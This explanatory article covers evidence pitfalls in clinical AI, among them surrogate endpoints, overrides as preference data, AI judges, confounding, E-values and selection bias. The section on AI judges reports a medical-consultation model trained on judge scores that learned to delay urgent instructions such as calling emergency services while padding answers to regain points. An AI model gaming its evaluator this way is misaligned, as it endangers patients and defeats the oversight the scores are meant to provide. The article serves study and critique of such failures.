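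Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care sets numerical thresholds for the strongest level of evidence. It considers a surrogate highly reliable if the correlation between a treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome it replaces has a 95% confidence interval with a lower bound of at least 0.85. It considers the surrogate invalid if the upper bound is 0.70 or less. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, which reports these thresholds, adds that researchers should validate a surrogate separately for each class of drug. In practice, appraisals often rely on weaker evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 37 surrogates in cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the English health service. Eleven had support from randomised trials, and seven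 had no supporting evidence.

A clinic could reasonably use blood pressure to adjust the dose of a drug that trials have shown to prevent strokes, but it would have less reason to rely on blood pressure when choosing a drug from a new class.

### Clinician overrides

In April 2026, Singh and colleagues proposed treating overrides as preference data. Chatbot developers already use such data. People compare two answers, and the developers train the model towards the kind that people prefer. In the clinical version, an override shows that a clinician preferred another treatment to the recommended one.

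Their main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%, and the clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. An experienced doctor might do this because the patient's potassium is too high, while a newly trained nurse practitioner might do it because he has never started anyone on the drug. The proposal therefore distinguishes five types:

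| Type of override | Why the clinician overrides | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows something the software doesn't, such as that the patient skips tablets | Add the missing information to the inputs |
| Judgment | She has the same information and disagrees | Revise the estimated value of the treatment |
| Workflow | She agrees but has no time at this visit | Leave the case out of training |
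| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Tell the software about the rule |
| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out | Revise the estimate of her skill and offer support |

Clinicians rarely label their overrides this way, so the software would have to estimate the probability of each type from the clinician's past behaviour, colleagues' choices and any reasons the clinician gave.

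The proposal also gives a formula for the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative *a′* to the recommendation *r*:

P(*a′* preferred to *r* | *s*, *c*, κ) = σ( β(κ) × [R(*s*, *a′*, *c*) − R(*s*, *r*, *c*)] ), where β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

Here *s* is the patient's condition, *c* is the setting (including how the clinic gets paid), and R is the true value of a treatment. The clinician's capability κ runs from 0 to 1, and the constants β₀ and β₁ are both positive. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Suppose the drug is worth one unit more than a referral, β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 1. A clinician with a capability of 0.9 then has β = 1 and overrides 27% of the time. A clinician with a capability of 0.2 has β = 0.3 and overrides 43% of the time.

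The formula is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a system drops sound but difficult recommendations because too few clinicians feel able to follow them. In their example, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject the SGLT2 inhibitor because they doubt their own skill. A system that counts every response equally records 35 votes against the drug and 15 for it, and stops recommending it. The proposed system instead weights each response by β(κ). If the 35 have a capability of 0.2 and the other 15 have 0.9, the weighted totals are 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 against the drug and 15 × 1 = 15 for it, so the system keeps recommending it.

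However, this protection depends on the constants. With β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0.5, the weights become 1.1 and 1.45, and the drug loses by 38.5 to 21.75. Also, because β is always positive, the formula gives even the least experienced clinician less than a 50% chance of rejecting a sound recommendation, so it can't account for a group in which 70% reject one. In the formula, less skill makes choices more random, but clinicians who lack confidence may refer patients quite consistently.

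The proposal infers each clinician's capability from how well the current model predicts their choices, so a good doctor who often catches the model's mistakes could get a low score. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and want to check the finished model against patient outcomes, using methods that account for confounding. They also warn that if a system wrongly stops showing a recommendation, nobody can accept or reject it, so the mistake may never be discovered.

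The people who wrote the proposal all work for Altitude, a company that has such a system in live use, and the proposal grew out of that work. When they published it, validation was under way and they had no results to report.

Evidence from Kenya supports the view that an override is an unreliable sign that advice was bad. An expert panel there reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. It considered the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice justified in only 284 cases. Training the software to avoid overrides would probably have made it worse, at least in the panel's opinion.

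Overrides are more useful for finding cases to investigate. If ten doctors reject a drug because their patients have high potassium, a developer can check the laboratory results the same day. An override without a reason should not change a recommendation until someone has found the reason or checked the outcomes.

### AI judges' scores

Teams may first use an AI judge to measure performance, but they often act on its scores. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that once a team uses the scores to select a prompt or train a model, the judge has become part of the intervention. The team then favours outputs the judge scores highly, including those with errors it does not detect.

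Their example is a scribe, software that drafts notes of medical visits. Suppose a team tests two prompts on 100 visits in which the doctor tells the patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The instruction is missing from 20 of prompt A's notes and five of prompt B's. The judge doesn't detect omissions and gives higher scores to tidier notes, so A scores 8.6 out of 10 and B 8.3. The team installs A, and patients get four times as many notes without the instruction as they would have with B.

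AI judges have trouble detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges scored deliberately damaged copies of clinical notes below the intact originals. Across eight designs, the judges ranked the pair correctly 79–94% of the time when the copy contained an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Telling the judges to check for completeness helped only a little. Listing the facts in the visit transcript and looking for each one in the note worked better. The more sensitive version of this method caught 37% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6% of the intact ones. The researchers run AI judges commercially, which if anything makes the poor results more credible.

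The wording of the instruction can matter even more. In *One note in three* (2026), the same team gave a model 1,295 possible errors in notes from three commercial scribes. The model confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject any error it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The model, notes and transcripts were the same both times. Neither figure is the true error rate, and a hospital that reworded its instruction between two versions of a scribe could easily mistake the resulting change in confirmed errors for a change in the software.

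Such errors can change which software a hospital chooses. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found that replacing a panel of experts with an AI judge changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons between German discharge summaries. Training a model on the scores can also make its answers worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a model for medical consultations that learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. By physicians' criteria, its answers were less appropriate than before training, although the study did not measure harm to patients.

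A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss the unsafe ones. If five of 100 notes are unsafe, a judge that passes every note agrees with the clinicians on 95 but misses all five. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians to review a random sample of the outputs that a judge has passed. With that check, a judge seems acceptable for monitoring and for flagging possible problems.

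One proposal is to test any change based on a judge's scores independently before it reaches patients. The team compares the new version with the one it would replace, using cases kept sealed during development. The assessors did not help build the judge or choose the new version, and they don't know which version produced each output or how the judge scored it. The team sets the pass mark in advance and examines harms and subgroups separately. If it uses the results to revise the software, it needs new cases for the next test. A minor, low-risk change might need only this comparison and a monitored introduction, but a high-risk change that affects many patients and is hard to undo should also undergo a prospective evaluation in normal clinical use.

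Abou Mrad and colleagues propose an additional test for developers who say that an AI judge's labels can replace clinicians' labels. The developers would train two otherwise identical models, one on each kind of label, and show that the model trained on the judge's labels is not worse by more than a margin set beforehand. The researchers found no prospective study that had made this comparison. They say their proposed requirements still need testing, and disclose that one author co-founded a company that builds infrastructure for autonomous clinical AI.

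Even blinded clinicians' ratings of treatment recommendations are a substitute for outcomes. A panel that believed in raising HDL cholesterol could have approved torcetrapib in good faith. Abou Mrad and colleagues ask that the measure match the claim. Ratings might therefore be enough to show that a scribe writes better notes, but showing that patients live longer requires data on deaths.

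## Confounding in comparisons of treated and untreated patients

Doctors tend to give drugs to the patients who need them most, so even a complete record of deaths can make a good drug look dangerous. This is an example of confounding by indication, which occurs when the reason for prescribing a treatment, such as the severity of the illness, also affects the outcome.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have a severe form of a disease and 1,000 have a mild form. A drug cuts the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

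| | Deaths among treated patients | Deaths among untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Mild | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

The drug helps both groups, but the bottom row makes it look harmful. If all 2,000 patients took it, 350 would die (17.5%), and if none did, 500 would die (25%). The drug therefore lowers mortality by 7.5 percentage points on average, but the crude comparison shows a rise of 9 points because severe cases make up 80% of the treated patients and only 20% of the untreated.

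If the record includes severity, an analyst can compare patients who were about equally ill. The drug lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points in the severe half and five in the mild half, an average of 7.5. Reweighting the patients, a method covered later, gives the same answer. But if nobody recorded severity, the analyst has only the death rates in the bottom row, and adding a million patients would leave them at about 25% and 16%. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) note in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* that a larger sample does not remove bias from a hidden confounder.

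The choice of treatment depends on how the doctor expects the patient to fare, but that expectation is often hard to record, and the doctor may never write it down. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for drug research, notes that some epidemiologists call the resulting bias "intractable".

### Followed and overridden recommendations

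Comparing followed recommendations with overridden ones has the same flaw, even when the software gave every patient the same advice. Suppose the software had recommended the drug to all 2,000 patients in the example. The treated patients are then those whose doctors followed the advice, and the untreated patients are those whose doctors overrode it. The death rates are still 25% for treated patients and 16% for untreated patients, so overriding good advice appears to save lives.

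The error can also make the software look better than it is. Suppose it recommends an operation for 1,000 patients. Half of them are frail, which surgeons can see but the record does not show. With or without the operation, 30% of the frail patients and 10% of the others die. Surgeons follow the advice for 100 of the 500 frail patients and 400 of the 500 others. Deaths are then 70 of 500 (14%) where they followed it and 130 of 500 (26%) where they overrode it. The operation seems to cut deaths by almost half, although it has no effect. Even if it killed an extra four patients in every 100, the death rate where surgeons followed the advice would be 18%, still below the 26% where they overrode it.

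*AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of software for hospital cancer teams, found that teams had sometimes rejected the software's advice because of a patient's other illnesses, earlier side effects or wishes, none of which the software had received.

### The asthma case

Confounding also affects what a model learns. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested several kinds of software for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit. One program produced readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, but this was because they had received intensive care.

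A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The team decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could tell what similar patterns it contained. Logistic regression had also learned to treat asthma as protective, but the team could see the number responsible and change it.

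Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate but still readable model to 14,199 patients from the same project. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. They proposed deleting such terms from the model or having experts redraw them.

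*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) criticises that repair. The model estimated how likely patients were to survive with usual hospital care, but the hospitals wanted to know who would survive at home. Changing the asthma term doesn't fix this, because the terms for age and blood pressure also describe patients in hospital. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) says the model should have estimated the risk if all patients received the same quality of care. The criticism seems right. Doctors could notice the error because the model was readable, but records of hospital patients could not show the correct risk for asthma patients at home.

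### Did patients do better because of the recommendation?

A large study of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, shows how researchers now compare patients whose treatment matched a model's advice with patients whose treatment did not. Doctors usually treat septic shock first with norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, and may add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on the records of 3,608 patients in California to derive a rule for the best time to add vasopressin. They then tested the rule on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of these patients would have received vasopressin, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted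 odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

It is tempting to conclude that the rule gives good advice. That argument needs three premises:

1. Patients who got the recommended treatment did better than those who did not.
2. The two groups would have fared equally well on the same treatment.
3. A recommendation is good if the recommended treatment helped the patients who got it.

Whether matched patients did better depends on whose outcomes the hospital recorded, which the next section covers, and on what counts as a match. Among 2,362 patients who got vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour. The link between matching and survival was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, or when they gave equal weight to each of the goals the rule was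 trained on. Timing alone can also create a difference in survival between matched and unmatched patients. If software recommends a drug for the second day, a patient who dies on the first day cannot have received it and may count as a mismatch.

A good reply to this objection is that the main result was similar in all three outside datasets, and that researchers can fix the definition of a match before they see any outcomes. For the vasopressin study, the results probably were similar under the definition the researchers chose.

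In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) compared their model's recommended doses with the doses doctors gave to 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis. Deaths were lowest when the two doses were close, which seemed to support the model. But the researchers got much the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small, so the patients whose doses matched the recommendations were largely those who had needed little treatment.

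More recently, in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three language models, all now superseded, to choose treatments for 13,614 Korean patients with liver cancer whose doctors had treated them years earlier. In early disease, patients whose actual treatment matched ChatGPT's choice had a 26% lower death rate than the others, after adjustment. In advanced disease, patients whose treatment matched had a 65% higher death rate.

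The doctors had not seen the model's recommendations. In early disease, the model often recommended surgery, but doctors avoided it in patients with weak livers, so the patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation were sicker from the start. In advanced disease, the model often recommended drugs or supportive care, but doctors treated the tumour directly in patients whose livers still worked well, so the patients whose treatment differed were healthier from the start.

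Analysts can adjust for such differences when they are recorded. Yang and colleagues balanced the groups closely on every recorded factor they checked, but the death rate for matched patients was still 15% lower in early disease and 51% higher in advanced disease. They attribute the pattern to differences between patients rather than to the quality of the advice. The registry had no detailed scans showing, for example, whether a surgeon could have removed the tumour.

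Researchers still use agreement as evidence. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used 47,144 intensive care stays to train two models, one to reduce only pain and the other to reduce both pain and deaths. Closer agreement with doctors was associated with slightly higher mortality for the pain-only model (correlation 0.119) and lower mortality for the other (−0.316). The researchers traced this difference to patients with many other illnesses, for whom the two models recommended different doses, and suggested that training on survival gives safer advice. They may be right, but agreement could also differ because doctors treat very ill patients differently, in which case the correlations partly measure how ill the patients were.

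Gutman and colleagues offer a better defence of the second premise. People usually weigh only a few factors in a decision, so a team that asks clinicians how they choose may be able to record most of those factors, or blood tests that stand in for them. This argument is most convincing for a single decision at a fixed time, such as whether to operate. Gutman and colleagues concede that doctors may also respond to things they are not conscious of, and that no test of the data can show that every relevant factor has been recorded.

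A drug can help the patients who receive it even when following every recommendation to prescribe it would bring no overall benefit. Suppose software recommends a drug for 1,000 patients. Doctors follow the advice for 800, and the drug prevents 40 deaths. They override it for the other 200, who have failing kidneys, because the drug would have caused 40 deaths among them. Treating all 1,000 would therefore have led to as many deaths as treating none.

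Doctors can override the software, so it is reasonable to judge the two together rather than the software alone. This requires comparing patients whose doctors have the software with patients whose doctors do not, ideally chosen at random. Records of followed and overridden advice don't provide that comparison. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, made a similar point about the vasopressin study, which in her view does not show that the software chooses better than doctors do.

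The argument fails mainly because of its second premise. Better outcomes in matched patients are a reason to test a recommendation further, as Kalimouttou and colleagues propose to do in randomised trials.

### When treatment responds to earlier results

In intensive care, doctors revise treatment as results come in, and those results partly reflect earlier treatment. Time-varying confounding arises when a factor that changes over time, such as blood pressure, influences both the next treatment and the outcome. It is especially hard to adjust for when earlier treatment has also changed that factor.

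Suppose 1,000 patients arrive in shock, and 500 of them, chosen at random, get an early dose of a drug. Six hours later, 100 of the patients who got the early dose and 250 of those who didn't have low blood pressure. Of the patients with low blood pressure at that point, 40% die, compared with 10% of the rest. In total, 80 patients (16%) die with the early dose and 125 (25%) die without it, so the early dose works.

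At six hours, doctors give a second dose to 80% of the patients with low blood pressure and 20% of the others. Suppose this dose has no effect. Of the 410 patients who get it, 125 (30%) die, compared with 80 (14%) of the 590 who don't. The analyst has to compare patients with the same blood pressure at six hours to see that the second dose is useless rather than harmful.

The same adjustment makes the early dose appear useless. Among patients with low blood pressure at six hours, 40% die whether or not they had the early dose, and among the rest, 10% die either way. The early dose saves lives by raising blood pressure, but the analyst has compared only patients whose pressure ended up the same. An ordinary adjustment for blood pressure at six hours cannot correctly estimate the effects of both doses.

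The remedy is to analyze each decision separately, adjusting only for what happened before it. Kalimouttou and colleagues did this for every hour, reweighting patients according to their chance of receiving the treatment they received. Their data included 14 measurements that changed over time, among them blood pressure and lactate, a blood marker of shock. This method is much better than a single comparison of treated and untreated patients, but it depends on the timestamps described earlier, and the record must include every important reason for every hourly decision. A doctor who starts vasopressin because the patient's skin has become mottled may not record that reason.

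A developer can also leave out a confounder that the hospital recorded. Reinforcement learning software usually works from a summary of the patient's history, which may omit something that guided the doctor. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' current measurements into 100 groups and trained a sepsis policy on the groups. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. At most one of these conflicting policies can be the best, and accuracy on past records would not show which.

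### How strong would a missing factor have to be?

Sensitivity analysis asks how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to treatment and outcome to overturn a finding. It cannot show whether such a factor exists. One common measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2016. It is the smallest risk ratio that the factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond everything already recorded, to explain the whole association. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

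E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If the ratio is below 1, the analyst first divides 1 by it. In the example of the useless operation, the death rates were 14% and 26%, so the ratio is 0.54, its inverse is 1.86, and the E-value is about 3.1. The missing factor was frailty, which tripled the risk of death and was four times as common among patients whose surgeons overrode the advice. A factor's association with either death or treatment can be slightly below the E-value if its other association is above it.

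Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46 for vasopressin, based on an odds ratio of 0.81. Many of their patients died, and when an outcome is common, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio. For common outcomes, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio before calculating the E-value. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, its inverse is 1.11, and the E-value formula then gives 1.46. The same calculation for 0.91, the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, gives about 1.27.

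These are low values for such sick patients. The data did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors treated it, such as by draining an abscess. Suppose prompt drainage lowers mortality from 45% to 30%, and 70% of patients whose treatment matched the rule received it, against 40% of the others. Mortality would then be 34.5% and 39%, an odds ratio of 0.82, even if vasopressin timing made no difference. The drainage figures are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. The researchers themselves say that early vasopressin may be a sign of a more vigilant team.

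The paper says that a factor would create a false benefit if it raised both mortality and the likelihood of following the rule, but such a factor would hide a real benefit. To create a false benefit, a factor would have to make patients more likely to follow the rule and less likely to die, or less likely to follow it and more likely to die.

They also looked for associations that should not exist. Matching the rule was not significantly related to whether patients died in odd-numbered or even-numbered time blocks (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This is a useful check on the calculations but a poor test for confounding by severity, because how ill patients are does not affect which of the two kinds of block they die in.

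No E-value is high enough to rule out confounding in every study. *Causality or confounding?* describes an analysis that linked antidepressants to miscarriage with a risk ratio of 1.41, which gives an E-value of 2.17. Heavy drinking had risk ratios above 2.17 with both antidepressant use and miscarriage, so it could have explained the finding. An E-value is useful when compared with the risk ratios of known factors. For example, if recorded severity has a risk ratio of 3 with both treatment and death, an unrecorded part of severity could well reach a risk ratio of 1.46 with both.

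The E-value for the main estimate can also be falsely reassuring when the estimate is imprecise. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, a 2026 study, reports an E-value of 2.19 for one of its main estimates but 1.00 for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. An E-value of 1.00 there means that the interval includes no effect, so chance alone could account for the result.

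Agreement with a randomised trial is more reassuring. *Enhancing evidence-based care using trial emulation in electronic health records* used routine records to estimate how the diabetes drug empagliflozin affects deaths. Its E-value was 1.98, close to the others. But among patients who would have qualified for the published trial, its results also met every criterion the researchers had set in advance for agreement with that trial. A hospital can run the same check on its own records for any treatment whose effect a trial has already measured.

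Gutman and colleagues propose building sensitivity analysis into the recommendations. For each kind of patient, the developer chooses how much hidden confounding to allow for and calculates the range of effects that remain possible. If a drug seems to prevent five deaths per 100 patients, but the range runs from 11 prevented to two caused, the software makes no recommendation. Data from more patients would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but reducing the uncertainty due to confounding would require the hospital to record the missing factor.

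## Selection of the patients whose outcomes are recorded

Suppose 1,000 patients receive a treatment and 600 of them recover. Half of the recovered patients return for follow-up, compared with 80% of the others, who are still ill and want help. The record then shows 300 recoveries among 620 patients, or 48%, although the true rate is 60%. Every entry is accurate, but the recorded rate is too low because it leaves out the 380 patients who did not return, 300 of whom had recovered.

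Selection bias is the distortion that arises when the patients whose outcomes a hospital records differ from those whose outcomes it does not. Assigning treatment at random prevents confounding, which comes from the way patients are chosen for treatment, but it does not prevent selection bias, because selection can happen after treatment.

For example, suppose the treatment above has no effect and a coin toss decided who got it. Of another 1,000 patients who went without it, 600 also recovered. The clinic has promised these patients the treatment at their follow-up visit, so 80% of both the recovered and the unrecovered return. Their recorded recovery rate is 480 out of 800, or 60%, and the treatment appears to lower recovery by 12 percentage points. If the untreated patients had returned at the same rates as the treated patients, both groups would have a recorded recovery rate of 48%, and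 the comparison would correctly show no effect even though the true rate in both groups is 60%.

If patients can opt out of having their records used, and their choice depends on both their treatment and their health, the treatment can seem to have an effect even when it has none. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. An investigator looks up at the sky in front of some pedestrians, chosen at random, and notes which pedestrians look up. She can use data only from those who later consent. Shy people, who seldom look up, tend to refuse, and so do people who feel tricked because she looked up in front of them. Shy people whom she tricked have two reasons to refuse, so few of them remain in the data, and looking up seems contagious even if it isn't.

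### Patients who never enter the record, or leave it

A recommendation system's record may omit most patients because doctors consult the system only for some cases. Suppose the software gives good advice in 95% of 800 routine cases and 70% of 200 difficult ones, or 90% overall. Doctors consult it for 40 of the routine cases and 160 of the difficult ones. The record then shows good advice in 150 of 200 cases, or 75%, which underestimates how well the software would perform if a hospital used it for every patient. If doctors consulted it mainly for routine cases, the record would overestimate its performance.

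Other patients leave before anyone can measure their outcomes. In the textbook's example of an HIV treatment, some treated patients drop out of a study because of side effects, and others drop out because they are severely ill. Patients who have side effects but stay are less likely to be severely ill. The remaining treated patients are therefore healthier than the remaining untreated ones, so a treatment with no effect on survival appears to prevent deaths.

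*Bias in studies of prenatal exposures using real-world data* (2025) distinguishes two ways that a pregnancy's outcome can be missing from a hospital's records. A woman with a serious illness may be referred to another health system, so her original hospital doesn't record the outcome. Or she may not seek care because of the outcome itself, as when she has an early miscarriage that she can manage at home. The first problem is easier to correct because the hospital probably recorded her illness before she left.

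Death can also prevent an outcome from being observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest to predict who would recover if life support continued. Nobody could observe this outcome for 1,429 of the patients (57%), because staff had withdrawn or limited life support or another event, such as organ failure, had intervened. If a developer counts all these deaths as failures to recover, the new model will partly learn when doctors stopped treatment in the past.

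### Tests that only some patients get

The system's advice can determine which outcomes become known. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The system recommends a confirmatory test for 200 patients, including 70 of those with the disease, and doctors test nobody else. The record then contains only those 70 cases, and the 30 missed patients look the same in it as untested healthy patients. The system's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it recommends for testing, appears to be 100% but is 70%.

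Verification bias is the distortion of accuracy figures that occurs when only some patients get the confirming test. It is common when the test is invasive. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of methods for assessing thyroid lumps, found it to be the most frequent source of bias in the studies it covered. Usually only lumps that had been surgically removed had a confirmed diagnosis, and surgeons tend not to remove lumps that look harmless. Cancer is therefore more common in the studies than in the clinic, which makes positive results seem more reliable than they are and negative results seem less reliable than they are.

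Computer scientists use the term selective labels for the wider problem of someone's decision determining whose true outcome is known. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes the choice a developer faces. If the developer leaves out the 800 untested patients in the example, the next model will be trained only on people the old one flagged, and it might do badly on everyone else. Counting the 800 as healthy, which is common practice, would train the model on 30 sick patients wrongly labeled as healthy.

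### Unequal testing

Counting untested patients as healthy does more harm to groups that doctors test less often. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, measured such differences in two American emergency departments, one in Boston and one in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They paired each visit by a Black patient with one by a White patient of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and the same urgency score. Visits without a match were left out, so 94,320 remained in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor. The Boston results were:

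| Test | White patients | Black patients | Difference (95% interval), in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) |
| Blood culture, for infection | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.2) |
| Troponin, for heart damage | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 (−2.6 to −1.6) |

The Ann Arbor results were similar. In Boston, the gap in blood counts was 9.1 points before matching, so age, sex, complaint and urgency accounted for most of it. The remaining differences are small, and the one for troponin is in the opposite direction.

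A small difference in testing can still affect a model. Suppose serious infection is equally common in both groups and one blood culture in ten finds it. In 10,000 visits by each group, doctors would record 103 infections among White patients and 95 among Black patients. A model that counted untested patients as uninfected could learn that Black patients had an 8% lower risk. That is probably an upper estimate, since doctors are likely to suspect infection least in the patients who narrowly miss being tested. The study could not establish why doctors ordered the tests, and White patients may have had unnecessary ones. The matched Boston sample also covered only 51% of Black patients' visits.

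An earlier paper, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022), examined when unequal testing makes a model worse for one group. It simulated two groups of patients, labelled every untested patient healthy, and compared how well the resulting model ranked patients by risk in each group. When doctors tested too few of the higher-risk group, the gap in AUC between the groups grew as doctors missed more cases. When they tested too few of the lower-risk group, the gap never exceeded 0.01. In theory, there is no gap if the groups have the same features and the same risks, even if doctors test one group less. But AUC measures only ranking, and the model in that case would still underestimate everyone's risk because some of the sick patients it learned from had been labelled healthy.

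### How diagnoses can reinforce a mistaken belief

If a model underestimates a group's risk and doctors follow its advice, they will test that group even less, and the next set of records will seem to confirm the low risk. This can also happen without software, because doctors look for a disease in the patients they think are likely to have it, and researchers then describe the disease from the patients whom doctors diagnosed.

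*Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis*, published in 2024, examines this loop with four simulations. In the model, an imperfect diagnostic process finds some cases of a disease more readily than others. The researchers summarised the diagnosed cases as if they were all the cases, and considered the effect of doctors relying on that summary. When severe cases were easier to diagnose, mild ones went undiagnosed, and the disease increasingly seemed rarer and less varied than it was. When doctors' ideas about risk factors affected whom they diagnosed, differences between groups could grow from one round to the next. The fourth simulation extended the analysis to delays in diagnosing and treating a disease that gets worse over time.

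An invented example shows how doctors acting on a mistaken belief can collect data that seem to confirm it. A disease is equally common in men and women, and one test in ten finds it in either sex. A clinic can do 200 tests a year. Its doctors think women are at higher risk, so they start with 120 tests for women and 80 for men, and each year they move 20 tests to whichever sex had more diagnoses the year before.

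| Year | Tests (women / men) | Diagnoses (women / men) | Apparent risk in women relative to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 / 80 | 12 / 8 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 140 / 60 | 14 / 6 | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 160 / 40 | 16 / 4 | 4 times |

Dividing diagnoses by tests would have given 10% for both sexes every year. A clinic can calculate this rate only if it keeps the negative results and knows who was tested.

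The simulations show that such loops are possible, but not how often they occur. Real examples are harder to interpret because groups can differ in their risk, their symptoms and how doctors examine them, all at the same time. Patient Safety Learning's *Feedback loop failure modes in medical diagnosis* (2024), a summary of the study, gives heart attacks as an example. Doctors investigate men with "classic" symptoms more often than women with "atypical" ones, so women are underdiagnosed and underrepresented in the evidence. Lupus may show the opposite bias. Inside Lupus Research's *Study Finds Diagnostic Bias May Contribute to Misdiagnosis* reports that men may be diagnosed late partly because doctors associate the disease with Black women. But women do get lupus more often, so a doctor who ignored sex would discard useful information. The simulation study also warns against overcorrection.

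### What can be done about missing outcomes

The most cautious remedy is to calculate how much the missing outcomes could change the result. In the example at the start of this section, the recovery rate would be 30% if none of the 380 missing patients had recovered and 68% if all of them had. These bounds require no assumption about why patients stayed away. However, the gap between them always equals the share of patients who are missing, here 38 percentage points, so the range is often too wide to be useful.

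Bounds are more informative when few outcomes are missing. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs. An ophthalmologist graded the photographs whether or not the software had flagged them, which avoids most verification bias. However, 33 of the 1,085 examinations had no complete report. Among the patients with complete reports, the software flagged all 25 who needed a referral. It had cleared 15 of the 33 patients without one. If all 15 needed a referral, the software's sensitivity would be 62.5% (25 of 40) instead of 100%. That seems very unlikely, since none of the 780 cleared patients with complete reports needed a referral, but a single missed case among the 15 would reduce the sensitivity to 96%.

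**Following up a random sample** of the missing patients is usually the best remedy. The clinic in the first example could telephone 95 of its 380 missing patients, chosen at random. It would expect to find about 75 recoveries, which implies about 300 among all 380. Adding the 300 recoveries already on record gives 600 out of 1,000, the true rate, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The method assumes that nearly everyone in the sample answers truthfully. If 15 don't answer and 63 of the other 80 have recovered, the bounds are 55% and 61%, before allowing for chance, which is still much better than the 30% and 68% without follow-up.

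The same approach works for verification bias. In the earlier example, doctors could test a random 80 of the 800 patients the software did not flag. They would expect to find three cases, which implies 30 among all 800 and a sensitivity of 70%. But with so few cases, the 95% interval would run from about 45% to 92%, so a hospital would need to test more patients or combine several years of results.

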